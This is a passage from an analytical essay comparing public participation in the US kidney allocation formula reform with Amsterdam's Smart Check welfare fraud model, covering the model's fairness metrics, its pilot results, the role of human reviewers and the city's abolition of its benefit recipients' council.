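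$$\text{young} = 20 + 0.7s, \qquad \text{older} = 80 - 0.5s$$

The older patient comes first if $s$ is below 50 and the younger one if it is above 50. With $s$ close to 100, the formula would favour the young much as LYFT did. A change of weights could therefore reverse the result of the old argument without anyone having to reopen it in public.

Another commenter asked whether very small differences in score mean anything, or whether the network should group similar patients. Chang raises the same problem about hard choices, and here people working with the system noticed it on their own.

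### When people skip the list

The weighted score was not in use in January 2026, in large part because of what humans in the loop were doing. Local organisations that collect donated organs are supposed to offer each kidney to patients in the order the software gives. Sometimes they skip patients, often because a kidney has been outside the body for hours and they know a hospital that will take it quickly. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency in charge, reviewed this practice and told the network to stop developing continuous distribution until it had dealt with the problem, according to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026).

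A working group then drafted a definition of an "offer", a faster procedure for kidneys that are hard to place, and ways to make organisations follow the rules. Lawyers, officials and the network's newly elected board were reviewing the drafts, which were due to go out for public comment.

Skipping the list may well save a kidney that would otherwise go to waste, so each override can be defensible. But the person next in line has lost the place that ten years of public bargaining gave them, and probably doesn't know it. If staff override the list often enough, they are running a different allocation policy from the one the public helped write.

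### Amsterdam's safeguards

Amsterdam's welfare department began designing Smart Check in 2019. Until 2007 it had visited every applicant at home, and more than half of its later investigations of applications found nothing wrong. Harry Bodaar, a city welfare policy adviser, wanted to check only people who needed checking. The city expected the model to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

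The designers took unusual care. They chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and left out gender, nationality and postal codes, since a postal code can reveal a person's ethnic group. The Pulitzer Center reported that the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

The Lighthouse Reports analysis of the first model shows what "fair" involved. The city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had staff look again at the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. There are several ways to compare the results:

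| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The city had adopted the second measure.

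It could not have satisfied all four. For example, suppose one group of 100 applicants has 25 bad applications and another group of 100 has 40. A model that catches 80% of the bad ones and wrongly flags ten people in each group is fair on the city's measure, but it flags 30 people in the first group and 42 in the second. A third of the first group's flags are wrong, compared with under a quarter of the second's. Among honest applicants, the model wrongly flags 13% of the first group and 17% of the second.

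To fix the first model, the team trained it with less weight on past cases of non-Western applicants with serious errors and more weight on those without errors, and did the reverse for Western applicants. This almost removed the gap the city cared about. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and everyone else. Hans de Zwart, the city's informal adviser, warned that the fix might also miss bias against smaller groups, such as women from migrant families.

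### The pilot and the flags

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. The Algorithm Register dates the pilot from April to July, while Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August. The model was supposed to lead to fewer investigations and find more that were justified. It led to more investigations, and its success rate was about the same as the caseworkers'.

The extra investigations probably occurred because the model's cut-off of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the past cases used to train the model deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. The city could have raised the cut-off, but that would not have explained why the bias had reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than others.

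Chance may explain some of this. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 61 women and 50 men, the gap would be 22%, but chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. The city also couldn't compare the model with caseworkers during the pilot, because the model had replaced their first screening. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. His team wanted about 12 more months to find out. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge, decided not to continue, and later told the council that other parties would rightly have criticised him if he had.

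According to the Algorithm Register, staff had training and written instructions to stop them trusting the model too much. The first employee could return a flagged application for normal processing, and income support staff could send an unflagged one for investigation. In the bias tests, a flag was "wrong" if the city's own staff had looked into it and judged it unjustified. So the reviewers did part of their job by stopping many of the model's mistakes from becoming bad decisions, and their judgments also made it possible to detect the bias.

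The reviewers could not spread the burden of being checked evenly, because the model largely determined whom they checked. If some reviewers agreed with its flags too readily, the tests undercounted its mistakes. The city admitted that deciding what was "worth investigating" was partly subjective, so the reviewers' opinions were both the safeguard and the standard for judging the model.

### What the recipients changed

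City staff first presented Smart Check to the Participation Council, the committee that represented people on benefits, in the autumn of 2021, about two years into the project. After two more meetings and six months, the committee stopped taking part and asked the city to end the experiment. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, recalled that the committee had distrusted the plan from the start. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, excessive paperwork and its own suspicion of claimants.

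The Amsterdam committee's comments changed some of the facts the model used but not its goal, while the kidney meetings changed the goal of the formula itself. One reason is timing, since the transplant community was still debating the goal when patients objected. Power probably mattered more, because UNOS needed a policy that doctors, patients and the federal government would all accept, whereas Amsterdam could proceed without its advisory committee's agreement.

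Neither case suggests that a good reviewer could have replaced public participation. Amsterdam's investigators could only accept or clear the files they were given. A transplant surgeon can decline a kidney for one patient but can't give older people in general a better chance. Many doctors also favoured the life-years goal, so a system that relied on their judgment might well have kept it.

The city ignored the committee's objection to Smart Check for 20 months and stopped because of the pilot, so the committee can't be credited with ending the project. Still, the committee had opposed the pilot partly because of the danger of discrimination, and Groot Wassink had to answer to an elected council that shared this concern. The recipients were right earlier, but only council members had the votes to make the city act on it.

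### Did the losers accept it?

The evidence from kidney allocation is encouraging but indirect. Stanford HAI reports that public input led to more agreement on a fair process. In 2025 someone could still argue against a new formula on the grounds that the community had rejected LYFT, which suggests that people treat the old decision as settled. But Holman went to court over geography, and nobody seems to have surveyed older patients on whether they consider their place on the list fair.

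In Amsterdam, the recipients were pleased that the model was stopped, but they still didn't get what they wanted. Van der Vliet, told that the city's own caseworkers were biased, replied, "we have always said that". Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, found the decision hard to accept because the city had gone back to a biased process without trying to correct it. A report the city promised on human bias has been postponed several times. De Koning doubted that the committee would ever have approved the model, because its members were too afraid of another scandal. He may be right, but then the consultation could have helped only if the city had been willing to accept a rejection.

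A right to appeal may not be enough to make people accept AI. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes research in which such a right only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI and did not change their basic opposition to it. The study recommends involving vulnerable groups in designing these systems, as Amsterdam did, at least in part.

### What it cost in time

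The kidney reform took about 11 years from UNOS's first steps to the new rules. During that time, long-lasting kidneys kept going to people who could not use them for long. If the 2014 rules saved, say, 1,000 extra years of life annually, then patients lost 1,000 years of life for every year of delay. Those patients were not at the meetings and never knew what they had lost. Lawyers caused some of the delay, and a formula imposed in 2008 might have ended up in court, so the public is not to blame for all of it. But anyone who praises the process should take those lost years into account.

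Participation took far less time in Amsterdam, with three meetings over six months in a four-year project. The city estimated that it spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. An honest discussion in 2019 of whether to build the model might have saved most of that money. But then the city would never have measured its caseworkers' bias, and that measurement was perhaps the project's most useful result.

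### The case against participation

Sceptics of public participation have a good deal of evidence. The people who come to meetings are rarely a fair sample, and in the kidney debate the worst-off patients may have been those whom no centre had put on the waiting list. Amsterdam's 15 committee members spoke for about 35,000 people. The Dutch national ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, found in *Inspraak mag geen vinkje zijn!* ("Participation must not be a box to tick", 2023) that people on benefits had rarely heard of the client councils that represent them. He based this on interviews with 19 recipients and talks with 11 councils, not on a national survey. He also found that many caseworkers did not know of the councils.

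Participation can also be for show. The ombudsman describes municipalities that consulted councils too late for them to change much. The councils' influence depended heavily on whether the responsible politician and one contact in the civil service were interested. But where councils did have influence, they made an important contribution to better policy. That is a reason to consult them earlier rather than not at all.

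Publishing information does not solve this problem. Amsterdam put Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, where anyone could read about it, but residents could not vote on it there. Auditors in Rotterdam found it unclear whom that city's register was meant to inform. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues tried to make a register more useful in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026). They asked eight people from a Dutch municipality, civil society organisations and ombudsmen's offices to map the system around Avola, a program that applies written welfare rules and advises caseworkers on who qualifies.

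The participants helped identify dangers that the register alone did not reveal. People might wrongly lose benefits, the program might get worse over time, and someone might have no way to contest a wrong decision. A few workshops and interviews produced this useful knowledge. But the researchers chose people who already work on such problems and did not include claimants. Identifying dangers also does not oblige a city to fix any of them.

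The sceptics' best example is Amsterdam's Participation Council, which the city abolished in January 2024, two months after Groot Wassink announced that he was stopping the pilot. In its notice, the city government said that an evaluation had found the system was not working properly, and did not mention Smart Check (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). For a year the city consulted welfare organisations without a formal council.

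Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) sets out the rules for the replacement council. The city executive appoints its six to 12 members, and former members of the old council may not join. The city says this gives other people a turn, but it also excludes the members who argued with the city about Smart Check. Under a change that Gemeente Amsterdam (2025) published that October, up to half of the seats can go to people who are neither on benefits nor from an organisation that represents people on benefits. The new council gets more staff support than the old one, and the executive must consider its advice if it arrives on time. The council has six weeks to respond to a request, which can be extended once by up to four weeks. After that, the executive may decide without its advice.
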